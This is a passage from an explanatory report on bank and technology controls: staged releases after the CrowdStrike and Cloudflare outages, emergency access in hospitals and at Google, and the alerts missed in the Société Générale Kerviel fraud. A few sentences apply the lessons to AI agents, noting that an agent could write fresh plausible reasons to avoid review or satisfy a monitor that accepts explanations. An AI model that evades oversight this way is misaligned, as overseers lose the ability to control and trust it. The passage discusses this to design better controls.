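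Swedbank argued that it had adequate policies and normally worked well, and that staff had failed to follow the process once. Finansinspektionen replied that a bank must also check that people follow its procedures, and none of Swedbank's controls had caught the deviation. The regulator fined the bank SEK 850 million, about 12% of the maximum. It treated the violation as a single event because it had investigated only this incident.

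Swedbank introduced more training, which may reduce such bypasses. A system that blocks any change without the number of an approved request would be more reliable, and the bank began developing such a function after the incident. It would still need emergency access for urgent repairs.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: updates that did not count as code

Swedbank's staff ignored the rules for a risky change. CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of computers in July 2024 with a type of change for which the rules required less caution.

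CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company released new versions of the program's code in stages, first to a few computers and then to more, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent content updates, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, to all customers at once after an automatic check.

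CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between the two kinds of update. A version of the program released in February 2024 included a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. The content updates that used this type in March and April accepted any value in the last field, so the program did not read it and nothing went wrong. On July 19, a new content update required a particular value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

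The automatic check passed the update because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the program's design, that the program would supply 21 values. The staged release of the code in February could not reveal the fault either, because nothing had yet triggered it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

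CrowdStrike had defined its class of risky changes too narrowly, as the bank in Hastings had when it kept no record of address changes. It had reason to treat content updates differently, because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow update leaves customers exposed. But if it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since begun releasing content updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

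Cloudflare had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. The company carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and one of its programs estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The program relied on a file listing the features it should examine. Cloudflare produced a new version of the file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network to respond quickly to new bots.

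That morning, engineers changed the permissions in a database. The change caused the query that built the file to return duplicate entries, which roughly doubled the file's size. The program normally used about 60 features and could handle at most 200. The enlarged file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed instead of rejecting the file. Many websites showed error pages for about three hours, and Cloudflare did not fully restore service until the evening, British time.

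Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not protect its customers, because any updated part could produce a bad file, which then went to all the machines that served customers. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated, so the network recovered and failed again, and staff at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare needed to release the file itself in stages to limit the damage.

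Both companies treated data files as less dangerous than code, although a bad data file could also stop the program that read it. Firms should classify a change by the worst damage it could do to the systems that receive it. An action gate that checked an AI agent's code but let the agent edit settings freely would have the same gap.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

The FCA's glossary describes several kinds of staged release. In a canary release, a firm runs the old and new versions side by side and sends perhaps 10% of the traffic to the new one. If that goes well, the firm gradually raises the share to 100%. In a rolling update, it replaces its servers a few at a time. The firm can also keep the whole old system running alongside the new one until it trusts the new one.

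Rollback means returning to the old version, and software can do this automatically. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail. A firm sends a tenth of its traffic to a new version and sets a rule that all traffic returns to the old version if more than 0.5% of the new version's requests fail over five minutes. Nobody has to wake up, find the cause or decide who is responsible. Knight Capital had no such rule when it installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers.

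To compare this with prior approval, suppose a firm releases a change to 1% of its customers, then to 10%, then to everyone, and that monitoring catches 90% of bad changes at each of the two early stages. Of every 100 bad changes, 90 reach only 1% of customers, nine reach 10% and one reaches everyone. On average, a bad change reaches

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8% of customers.

A board that approved or rejected full releases would have to catch about 97% of bad changes to do as well, which seems hard for people reading descriptions of software in a meeting.

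The calculation assumes that the two early stages miss different faults. But both could miss the same fault, for example if it affects only the month-end accounts. If 10% of faults can't appear in either stage and the first stage catches all the others, the average rises to 10.9%. Adding more short stages barely helps with such faults. The firm has to test the month-end run separately or extend the early stage until the run has happened.

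Monitoring also has to detect the fault. A crashed computer may send no error message, so the software should stop if the first group sends no reports. Rollback must work on a machine that has already failed, which was the problem for many CrowdStrike customers. At Swedbank, a sudden fall in completed deposits would have been an easy signal. If the bank had been able to try its change on 1% of accounts first, roughly 10,000 customers would have been affected instead of 960,000.

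*Change and release management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, argues that automation can justify moving inherently risky work such as patching into the pre-approved standard class once the process has a record of success. This is sensible if the firm can reliably reverse the change. Past success is weaker evidence, since CrowdStrike's earlier content updates had also worked, and a new update may use a part of the program that no earlier one used.

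Some changes are hard to release in stages. Larger firms told the FCA that they struggle to break up regulatory changes, which have varying specifications and fixed deadlines. Other changes are hard to undo. A bank can restore the previous version of its payment software in minutes, but it can't recall the wires that the faulty version sent. By the time Swedbank corrected the doubled deposits, some customers had already spent the money. For such changes, review beforehand is still worth some delay, and reviewers can ask for a small trial with a cap on the money it can move.

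## Emergency and temporary access that goes around the normal controls

A system that blocks every unapproved change, like the one Swedbank began developing, would also block an engineer who has to repair the bank's payments at three in the morning. Strict controls need an emergency exception because nobody can write rules that foresee every legitimate need. According to *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014), Povey, an early advocate of emergency access, argued that there will always be a gap between what an organization needs and what its security software can enforce. If a firm provides no official exception, staff may borrow a colleague's password, and the log will then show the wrong name.

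Hospitals need exceptions more than most organizations, because a doctor who can't see a patient's record may harm the patient. In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

### Opening a record in an emergency

Suppose an unconscious man arrives at a hospital. The doctor on duty tries to open his record, but the software blocks her because he is another department's patient, which triggers the emergency procedure. In a typical version, the software warns her that she is about to override the patient's security. It then requires her to re-enter her user name and password and give a reason, such as "unconscious, need to know allergies". The procedure waives the permission check but still verifies her identity so that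 the hospital can hold her to account.

The software then opens the record for a limited time, so that a single emergency doesn't give the doctor permanent access. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a digitally signed token that specifies which records she may see and when her access ends.

The software logs what she opened, marks it as an exception and alerts someone who can check the next day whether she was treating the man. The doctor must not be able to change the time limit or the log, or she could remove the control, as the prepaid-card thieves did when they raised their own withdrawal limits. Software can carry out all these steps every time, but the review usually needs a person with the time and knowledge to do it.

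### Access for one task

Emergency access is for people who unexpectedly need permissions their job does not normally allow. Just-in-time access replaces standing privileges for people who regularly need powerful permissions in their job, but only for short periods.

A database administrator might need her full rights for four hours a week. If she holds them permanently, a thief with her login can use them at any time. The firm can reduce that window to about 2% of the week by granting the rights only for each task. But most of this benefit is lost if the thief can request the rights himself and get them automatically, so the firm should also require a second person's approval or a genuine work ticket.

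Google requires both a business justification and another person's approval for access to its live services. It warns that permanent privileges can lead to accidents as well as abuse, but says that removing access completely may not be workable because its engineers have to maintain the services. *Design for Least Privilege*, an account of Google's practice by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, suggests that a firm can also grant access automatically for the length of an on-call shift. The engineer then doesn't have to find an approver in the middle of the night and has less need of emergency access.

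### When the exception becomes routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. The system granted access by role, with exceptions for needs that the roles did not cover. They studied how staff used the exceptions and the reasons staff gave, and concluded that the use was too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional.

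A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded, second-hand figures that appear to come from this study. Staff had granted themselves access to about half of 100,000 patients' records, and about 45% of users had done so. The review also mentions 12,298 staff, but it is unclear whether this counts all users or only the 45%.

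If the figures are right, staff made at least 50,000 exceptional accesses, and probably more, since they may have opened some records several times. At two minutes each, checking 50,000 would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. The review would also have revealed little, because many of the reasons staff gave were predefined or uninformative. A nurse curious about her neighbour can pick the same reason from a menu as a doctor treating an emergency. Røstad and Edsberg therefore judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse.

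Hospital staff often treat patients from other departments, so rules based on departments and roles force them to use the emergency access exception for ordinary work. The more often they use it, the harder it is to find the few accesses that need investigation. But when the reasons recorded in the log were informative, they showed which needs the normal rules should have covered.

For his master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) questioned panels of users and system administrators in several rounds and drew reports from the records system of a hospital trust in southern Norway. He found that staff still needed to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted. The panels' answers are better evidence of how the rules hindered work than of how often staff misused the exceptions.

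### A warning at a hospital in Porto

Portuguese law allows only a defined group of professionals to read patients' genetic reports. In May 2009, the São João hospital in Porto began showing a warning to anyone outside this group who tried to open one. The person could give a reason and continue. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the logs from before and after this change.

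| | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Times authorized staff opened a report | 159 | 567 |
| Times other staff opened a report | 842 | 3,071 |
| Times other staff gave up at the warning | | 2,537 |
| Other staff's share of reports opened | 84% | 84% |

Ferreira and colleagues say that the warning prevented 45% of the unauthorized attempts, which probably overstates its effect. One of the three people who overrode the warning most often did so 131 times and gave up 128 times, and the researchers suspect that some users closed the window and then tried again. People outside the authorized group accounted for the same share of opened reports as before. The hospital's exception was still the main way its staff got access to genetic reports.

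The reasons suggest the rule was too narrow. Staff claimed urgency in 40% of the overrides, claimed to belong to the authorized group in 27%, and wrote their own reason in the rest. In more than half of the written reasons, staff said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Letting doctors read the results of tests they ordered, if the law allowed it, could have avoided at least 525 of the 3,071 overrides.

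The person who overrode the warning 131 times claimed each time to belong to the authorized group. A reviewer could probably have found out with one telephone call whether the claim or the group's list was wrong, but the overrides continued for almost four years.

### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

The hospitals' exceptions were too easy to use. Facebook had the opposite problem when its engineers could not get into their own systems quickly enough to repair them.

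Facebook (2021) published an account the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's audit tool should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense if one location fails, since users can go to another. But all the locations lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew even though they still worked. Losing them also broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate.

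During the Facebook outage, engineers lost both their normal remote access and their "out-of-band" access, a separate route into the network. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but security there was designed to make the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even on site, and activating the secure access procedures took extra time. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* put the outage at seven hours and reported that employees were also locked out of their offices and could not use the company's Facebook-based login.

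Facebook said that greater day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right, but the company did not say how much of the delay was due to security or why the out-of-band access had failed. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add.

A firm can also recover faster without weakening its access controls if authorized people practise getting through them. Facebook had run "storm" drills that took a data centre or an entire region offline, but it had never simulated losing its whole backbone. It credits the drills with helping it restore services without another crash.

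An independent limit might have contained the original mistake. For automated updates, Barrett and colleagues suggest that each machine should require a token from a separate program that limits how fast changes spread. A bug in the updating software is unlikely to affect that program. If Facebook's routers had required a similar token before disconnecting, the faulty command might have taken down a few links instead of all of them.

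### Google's emergency access and second approvers

Google's emergency access bypasses the authorization system completely, because that system may be what has failed. Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting it to the engineers who keep services running. For Google's internal network, these engineers should be able to use it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. The panic rooms are a deliberate exception to Google's normal rule that a computer gets no privileges just because of where it is connected. Google should monitor every use of emergency access and test the mechanism regularly. The panic rooms are useful in an outage only if staff can enter them when the network is down.

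If an engineer opens a general command session, the access log may record only that she opened it, and someone with enough knowledge can often evade attempts to record the commands. Google therefore prefers narrow tools that do one thing, such as installing a particular configuration file. These tools also give a second person who approves their use a clearer idea of what he is approving.

Google calls this second approval multi-party authorization. It works like maker-checker and also makes a single stolen account harder to misuse. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the company applies similar limits to the code and settings employees deploy, so that nobody acting alone can reach user data indirectly without authorization.

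An engineer may find it hard to refuse a manager standing over her desk, so Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. Like Anderson, they warn that the same attack may work on both the requester's and the approver's computers. They therefore recommend that the requester also confirm very risky operations on a more secure phone.

Teams at Google usually review their own emergency access. A team might go through the past week's uses at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can tell whether someone needed an unusual resource. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may leave only one or two odd traces in each team's records. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, reviews can become a formality and emergency access can become routine. They give no figures for how often Google's staff use emergency access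 or how many misuses reviewers find.

### Measuring the use of exceptions

A firm can use five measures to check whether its exceptions are still exceptional and whether its emergency access works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exception rate | Exceptions divided by all completed operations | Hospital logs in Norway and Porto |
| Repeated reasons | Share of each person's exceptions that give the same reason | Porto's logs |
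| Share reviewed | Reviewed exceptions divided by all exceptions | Norwegian studies show that review can break down, but not what share is enough |
| Time to review | Median time from an exception to its review | Professional judgement |
| Time to gain access | Time an authorized person needs to get in during a drill | Facebook's outage, a single case |

None of these studies shows that improving a measure reduces misuse, and any target for them is a matter of judgement.

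A high exception rate usually means that the normal rules don't fit the work, as in Porto. At some firms in the FCA's study, emergency changes made up almost a fifth of all changes. A falling rate can also be a bad sign. In Porto, overrides with a written reason fell by almost 60% in 2012, and Ferreira and colleagues wondered whether staff had found other ways to get the reports, such as on paper.

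Reviewers can look first at reasons that are used repeatedly, but repetition doesn't prove misuse. A doctor who always writes that she ordered the test may be telling the truth. Google's staff can cite a ticket or customer case instead of writing a reason, and software can check whether the data they opened belongs to the customer in that case. This check would also work better for an AI agent than looking for repeated reasons, because the agent could write a new, plausible reason every time.

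Reviewing a random sample of exceptions works better against habitual snooping than against a single disastrous act. If a firm reviews a random share *r* of its exceptions, the chance that it reviews at least one of a person's *k* misuses is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. With 5% reviewed, that chance is 5% for someone who misuses access once and 64% for someone who does it 20 times. If reviewers recognize only half of the misuses they see, the chance of catching the repeat misuser falls to about 40%.

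Software can reduce the number of accesses that people have to review. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). The paper proposed using software to look for an explanation for each access, such as an appointment, so that people review only the unexplained ones. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that this method could explain over 94% of accesses. But if 6% of 4 million records remained unexplained, staff would still have 240,000 to review each week.

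How soon a firm needs to review emergency access depends on how long it can still repair the damage. A weekly review is soon enough to catch a deleted database if the firm keeps backups for 30 days, but too late for a fraudulent wire, which an American company usually has to notice by the following day.

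## Société Générale, 2008: alerts raised and not pursued

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had been hiding since 2005. Control staff had queried his trades dozens of times, often within days, and accepted his explanations.

The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), written by the bank's own inspectors. The bank had an interest in where the blame fell, and the inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left, or ask his assistant about possible collusion, because of the criminal investigation. But the French Banking Commission, which supervised the bank, was at least as critical of the controls in its July 2008 decision, printed in CECEI et Commission bancaire's *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008).

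### Real bets and fictitious hedges

Kerviel's desk sold customers products whose value rose or fell with a share or an index, and bought offsetting assets so that the bank carried little risk. It also tried to profit from small price differences between similar products. Traders in this business could bet on the market's direction only briefly and within strict limits, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

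Kerviel began in 2005 by betting about €10 million on shares in the insurer Allianz. By January 24, 2007, he had bet about €850 million on a fall in the German share index, using futures (contracts whose value follows the index). The bet reached €5.6 billion by the end of March and over €30 billion in July. He closed it, then built and closed another of similar size. By December 31 he had no hidden index bets left and a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between January 2 and 18, 2008, he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank sold the position over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

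The limit on the whole desk was €125 million, but it applied to the net position, meaning purchases minus sales. Suppose a trader buys €10 billion of futures and records a fictitious sale of €9.95 billion. His net position is €50 million, well within the limit, while his gross position (purchases plus sales) is almost €20 billion. Kerviel hid his bets this way. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that disguised his risk. He cancelled most of them before anyone had to confirm them with an outside party, then replaced them with new ones. He also made other false entries to hide his profits.

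He could do this because traders on his desk had wide powers to create, change and delete trades in the bank's software. The bank was already removing these powers from its traders, but was not due to reach his desk until 2008. His managers considered his products among the least risky on the desk, and the Banking Commission found that the bank had been slow to fix known weaknesses in activities with little market risk. The bank had judged the desk's risk by what its traders were supposed to do, although the software allowed them to do far more.

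The Commission also criticized the bank for not limiting gross positions or positions during the day. The bank replied that net limits were suitable for controlling market risk. The Commission accepted that they could be, but said they did not reveal very large individual transactions. A gross limit can also restrict honest traders who exploit small price differences, because they too need large offsetting positions. But even a limit of €5 billion would have stopped Kerviel by the end of March 2007 if the bank had calculated positions from the exchange's records and enforced the limit. It is doubtful that the bank would have enforced it, since the desk often exceeded its existing limits and staff treated them as warnings.

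### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted 74 e-mail exchanges between June 2006 and January 2008 in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. Press reports on the interim findings gave different totals. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* has 75, and Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* has 93.

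| Control | Alerts | How staff dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Blamed recording problems, told Kerviel and his managers, and checked that the figures returned to normal |
| Comparison of traders' results with the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Matching of trading and settlement records | 10 | Followed the procedure without verifying his answers |
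| Review of account balances | 7 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Checks on newly entered trades | 6 | Followed the procedure without verifying his answers |
| Comparison of trades between group companies | 5 | Accepted that he had named the wrong counterparty |
| Other controls | 8 | Mostly accepted an explanation or a cancellation; the last alert exposed the fraud |

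One alert concerned a trade due to mature on a Saturday. Another concerned 74,000 futures contracts on the German index, worth roughly €15 billion at the price implied by a later query from the exchange.

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had broken a procedure. The procedures required them to resolve discrepancies, and the task was complete once Kerviel cancelled or corrected the trade they asked about and the records matched. Staff did not have to check his story with anyone else or tell a superior, even when the sums were enormous. On seven occasions he supported his answers with forged e-mails. A monitor that asks an AI agent to explain a flagged action, and closes the case when it gets a plausible answer, would have the same weakness.

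The alerts were also scattered among about a dozen teams. The Banking Commission found that the control departments were organized by product, so nobody saw all the unresolved problems on one desk, and that the bank could not detect when many anomalies came from one trader. The desk's trading volume had also doubled in a year, and the department that processed its trades was understaffed.

But scattering explains only part of the failure, because some employees saw the pattern grow in their own work. In April 2007 an accountant found a €7 million discrepancy between Kerviel's trades and a sister company's records. The accountant found another of €242 million in May and two more in June, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Each time, colleagues attributed the difference to a mistaken counterparty, and the accountant did not escalate it.

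Managers who received warnings did not act on them. In April and May 2007, trade-processing staff told two of Kerviel's superiors about anomalies that he had explained incoherently. That November, the exchange Eurex sent the bank two letters about his trading, one of which mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts in two hours. The compliance department passed on his explanations, and his direct manager did not question them. His reported earnings had grown sixfold in a year to €43 million. They included €25 million from trading on the bank's own account, although the strategy he was authorized to use had earned about €3 million.

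Supervision was weakest when the large bets began. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007 and the bank did not replace him until April. In March, Kerviel approved the monthly results of his own main trading account, acting as both maker and checker.

### What joining the alerts would have cost

Five of the 74 alerts about Kerviel date from January 2007, and they came from three different teams. If the bank had referred every trader to an independent investigator after a third alert in one month, it would have referred Kerviel a year before the loss, when his index bet was still around €1 billion or less.

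It would also have singled out honest traders, though the inspectors give no alert counts for Kerviel's colleagues. After the fraud, the inspectors searched for other employees whose trades or warning signs resembled his. They examined 315 people and found nobody else using his methods. If each case took two days, the search would have occupied one investigator for about three years. A large bank can do that once, but repeating it every month would require a sizeable team, so the bank would have to rank people by the number and size of their unexplained alerts. Kerviel might well have been near the top, but the inspectors did not publish a ranking.

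### How the bank found the fraud

Eight fictitious contracts that Kerviel had recorded with a company inside the group exposed him. On January 2, 2008, he asked to change the counterparty to a small outside broker, which made it look as though the broker might owe the bank a huge sum. The risk department noticed on January 7, and the next day a support employee asked Kerviel to explain. She later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on January 9, the warning disappeared from the daily report, and the risk department closed the matter.

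A week later the trades turned up again. Banks must hold capital against the risk that counterparties will not pay, and the team that calculated this requirement was using data from January 8, which still included the eight cancelled trades. The trades distorted a figure that the team had to report, so its members had their own reason to persist. They asked Kerviel how he had re-recorded the trades, could not understand his reply and took the question to their manager.

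It still took four days to uncover the fraud. Kerviel named a different counterparty and produced another forged e-mail. On January 18 the problem reached senior managers in the trading division, one of whom proposed telephoning a contact at the supposed counterparty. The call-back on Saturday, January 19, showed that the trades were fictitious.

The same call on January 8 would have saved the bank a lot of money. If Kerviel built his €49 billion position evenly over the 13 trading days from January 2 to 18, it stood at about €19 billion that evening. The support employee only had to ask the other party whether the trades existed, which did not require understanding them.

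### When a detective control is enough

All the controls that produced the 74 alerts were detective, meaning they flagged suspicious activity but stopped nothing unless someone followed up. Preventive controls, such as a hard block on gross positions or a ban on traders deleting their own trades, would have worked without anyone having to respond to an alert.

| | Preventive control | Detective control |
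|---|---|---|
| Cost | Falls on every operation it covers, including honest ones | Falls mostly on operations that look wrong |
| Delay | Holds up the operation | Lets the operation through, but harm may grow until someone acts |
| Reversibility | Works even if the harm is permanent | Needs harm that someone can undo or make good |
| If nobody acts | A blocked operation stays blocked | A harmful operation stands |

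A detective control works only if someone notices the alert, doubts the explanation and has the authority to intervene. At Société Générale, accountants noticed discrepancies but had no authority to stop Kerviel from trading, and the managers with that authority did not investigate. Similarly, a monitoring desk at Citigroup did not pass on its alerts in 2022.

A firm can estimate whether a preventive check would cost less than it saves. Suppose a share *f* of operations is harmful, each causing an average loss of *L*, and existing detective controls recover a share *d* of that loss. A preventive check that stops a share *m* of harmful operations then saves an average of *fLm*(1 − *d*) per operation.

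Suppose one in 10,000 operations is harmful, each harmful operation loses $50,000 on average, and a check stops 90% of them. If the operations are entries in the firm's own ledger and staff can recover 95% of losses afterwards, the check saves about 23 cents per operation. If they are wires and the firm recovers only 20%, it saves $3.60. If the check costs $1 in staff time per operation, it is worthwhile for the wires but not for the ledger entries.

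This calculation relies on averages, so it can mislead a firm about losses large enough to ruin it. Kerviel's trades were thought to exceed the bank's market value, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*. The firm should also ask how large a loss could become before anyone finds it, and whether the firm could survive a loss of that size.

A detective control is enough if the firm can reverse the operation or recover the money, and if staff will find the problem before the harm grows too large. The bank could delete Kerviel's fictitious trades at no cost, but his futures were real, and the bank could close them only at the market price. How quickly staff must find a problem depends on how fast the harm grows. If the bank had discovered everything on December 31, it would have had an unauthorized profit of €1.5 billion and no open index bets,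 but less than three weeks later it faced one of the largest trading losses in history.

A preventive limit can also give detective controls more time. The bank lost about 13% of the January position's value. With a hard limit of €1 billion on the real position, the same market fall would have cost about €130 million, and a monthly check might have been tolerable.

The bank's reforms combined both approaches. According to Société Générale's *Rapport du Conseil d'administration à l'Assemblée générale* (2008), the bank introduced limits on the full size of positions, checks on cancelled and changed trades, and closer follow-up of alerts. It also created a department to oversee the security of operations, including an anti-fraud team. Nearly 200 people worked on the programme, which was to cost more than €100 million over two years, or about 2% of the loss. Not all banks learned the same lesson.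 In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion through a London trader, Kweku Adoboli, who had also hidden his bets behind fictitious hedges.

### Trader, managers and bank

Kerviel always said his superiors knew what he was doing. They denied it, and the bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors had not known about his methods or the size of his bets. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a later report that cited the growing number of alerts in 2007 as a reason to doubt the denials.

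In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and misuse of the bank's computers. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but overturned the damages because the lower courts had not taken the bank's failings into account. In 2016 an appeals court in Versailles held him partly responsible for the loss and reduced the damages to €1 million.

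The Banking Commission had already reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million, less than 0.1% of the loss. The Commission rejected the argument that management could not fix weaknesses it did not know about, and held the bank responsible for its controls regardless of what its directors knew.

Banks commonly divide this responsibility into three lines of defence. The managers who run a business are the first line and control its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance departments are the second and check the managers independently. Internal auditors are the third and test whether the first two work. At Société Générale, Kerviel's managers did not examine his trades, and the risk and compliance departments relied on what he told them. The auditors had found some of the weaknesses, including poor checks on cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to act on their recommendations. Having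 three lines can also encourage each group to assume that another has checked. In January 2008 an accountant sent an e-mail asking for an investigation of the eight contracts, which another department had already verified on the basis of forged documents. Because of that verification, he later described his e-mail as "an excess of zealousness".

Britain tried to make responsibility more personal with its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

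In April 2023 the PRA used its powers over senior managers to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620. Five years earlier, TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier running the system was ready, and that he should have probed the supplier's written assurances further. TSB itself paid a fine of £48.65 million.

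### Does personal liability change conduct?

The best evidence that liability affects bankers' risk-taking comes from the nineteenth century. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws on married women's property protected part of a household's wealth from a husband's creditors. The laws helped only bankers who married afterwards. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that began in 1873.

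The comparison is persuasive because the change in liability depended on when a banker married, which probably had little to do with his attitude to risk. But those bankers stood to lose family wealth if their bank failed, whereas a modern manager who misses an alert faces a small chance of a fine that may be less than a year's pay. The study also measured lending and borrowing decisions, so it is weak evidence about whether managers would question a trader's explanation.

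Evidence on the British regime is weaker. In a 2020 review, the PRA reported that the great majority of firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator otherwise, and the survey did not measure whether they had fewer failures. A stronger study would compare incidents at firms that came under the regime at different times, though firms that expect penalties may also become better at recording incidents or more reluctant to record them.

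The main objection to personal liability is that it produces paperwork. A manager who may have to prove that she took reasonable steps will collect reports, committee minutes and assurances from subordinates. Each signature protects the person above, but several signers may be relying on the same unchecked statement, as happened at Knight Capital. A statement of responsibilities still makes it harder to claim that nobody was responsible for an important task. Société Générale could have used one to assign every alert about a trader to a single manager with the power to suspend his trading.

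A firm can make sign-offs more informative by requiring anyone who closes an alert to record what they checked and whom they consulted other than the person under suspicion. On January 10, 2008, an accurate entry for Kerviel's eight contracts would have read: "Asked the trader, did not understand the answer, trades now cancelled." A supervisor who read that would have had good reason to reopen the case.

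## What loss data can show about authorization controls

Kerviel's case shows how controls can fail, but a single case cannot show how often they fail or how much money they save. Banks log their operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems or from external events such as fraud, and dozens of banks pool their data. These records give a fair picture of what goes wrong and what it costs. They are much weaker evidence about whether a second approver or a payment limit works, because they omit the losses that a control prevented and because the largest losses are so rare.

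### How a bank records a loss

Bank supervisors from around the world agree on common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* divides operational losses into seven types.

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Kerviel's unauthorized trades |
| External fraud | The theft from Bangladesh Bank |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Compensation for an injured employee |
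| Clients, products and business practices | The Commonwealth Bank's money-laundering penalty |
| Damage to physical assets | A flooded data centre |
| Business disruption and system failures | NatWest's outage in 2012 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Citibank's Revlon payment |

There is no separate loss type for failed authorization. If an inattentive second approver lets through a colleague's theft, a forged order and a typing error, the bank will file the three losses under three different types. The committee requires banks to describe the causes of each loss, in more detail for larger losses, but not to list the checks that the operation passed. In the EU, the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on the mandates in the operational risk loss group* (2025) proposes a common taxonomy and a method for sorting losses into it.

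The committee's threshold for recording a loss is €20,000, but national supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for larger banks. Losses with the same root cause count as one event, so if thieves steal 10,000 customers' card details from a bank and use them all, the bank records a single event. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account, so the same theft would add 10,000 cases to its total.

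Recorded losses also depend on whether a bank subtracts the money it gets back, as the Basel Committee requires. The Revlon payment was a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars before recoveries, but perhaps little more than legal costs after the last lenders settled. Someone who studied only net losses could therefore overlook one of the best-documented failures of three-person approval.

### Frequent frauds and costly errors

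ORX, an association owned by its member firms, has pooled banks' loss records since 2002. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) lists 1,292,110 events in the database, with gross losses (losses before recoveries) of €674 billion. For 2025, the *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2026) counts more than 62,000 events and over €13 billion in losses, the lowest total in five years. Only members and subscribers can see the full breakdown by type.

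ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports 34,445 external fraud events in 2024, the latest year with public figures. Fraud losses averaged €2.9 billion a year from 2019 to 2024, excluding 2020, when they reached €6.8 billion. If losses in 2024 were €2.9 billion, the average fraud would have cost about €84,000.

Losses from execution errors, such as failed transactions and accounting mistakes, fell in 2024, but the latest public amount is from 2023. They came to almost €8 billion that year, about half of all losses, according to ORX's *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade*. External fraud accounted for 56% of the events but only about a fifth of the money lost, at its usual €2.9 billion.

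Much of the 2023 fall in total losses came from improper business practices, where losses dropped to €3.2 billion from an average of €8.5 billion. A second approver on payments does little to prevent such losses. ORX suggests that better risk management and digital processes may explain the recent fall in total losses, and they could be part of the reason. Losses for recent years may also be understated because banks have not yet discovered all of them.

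### What the records leave out

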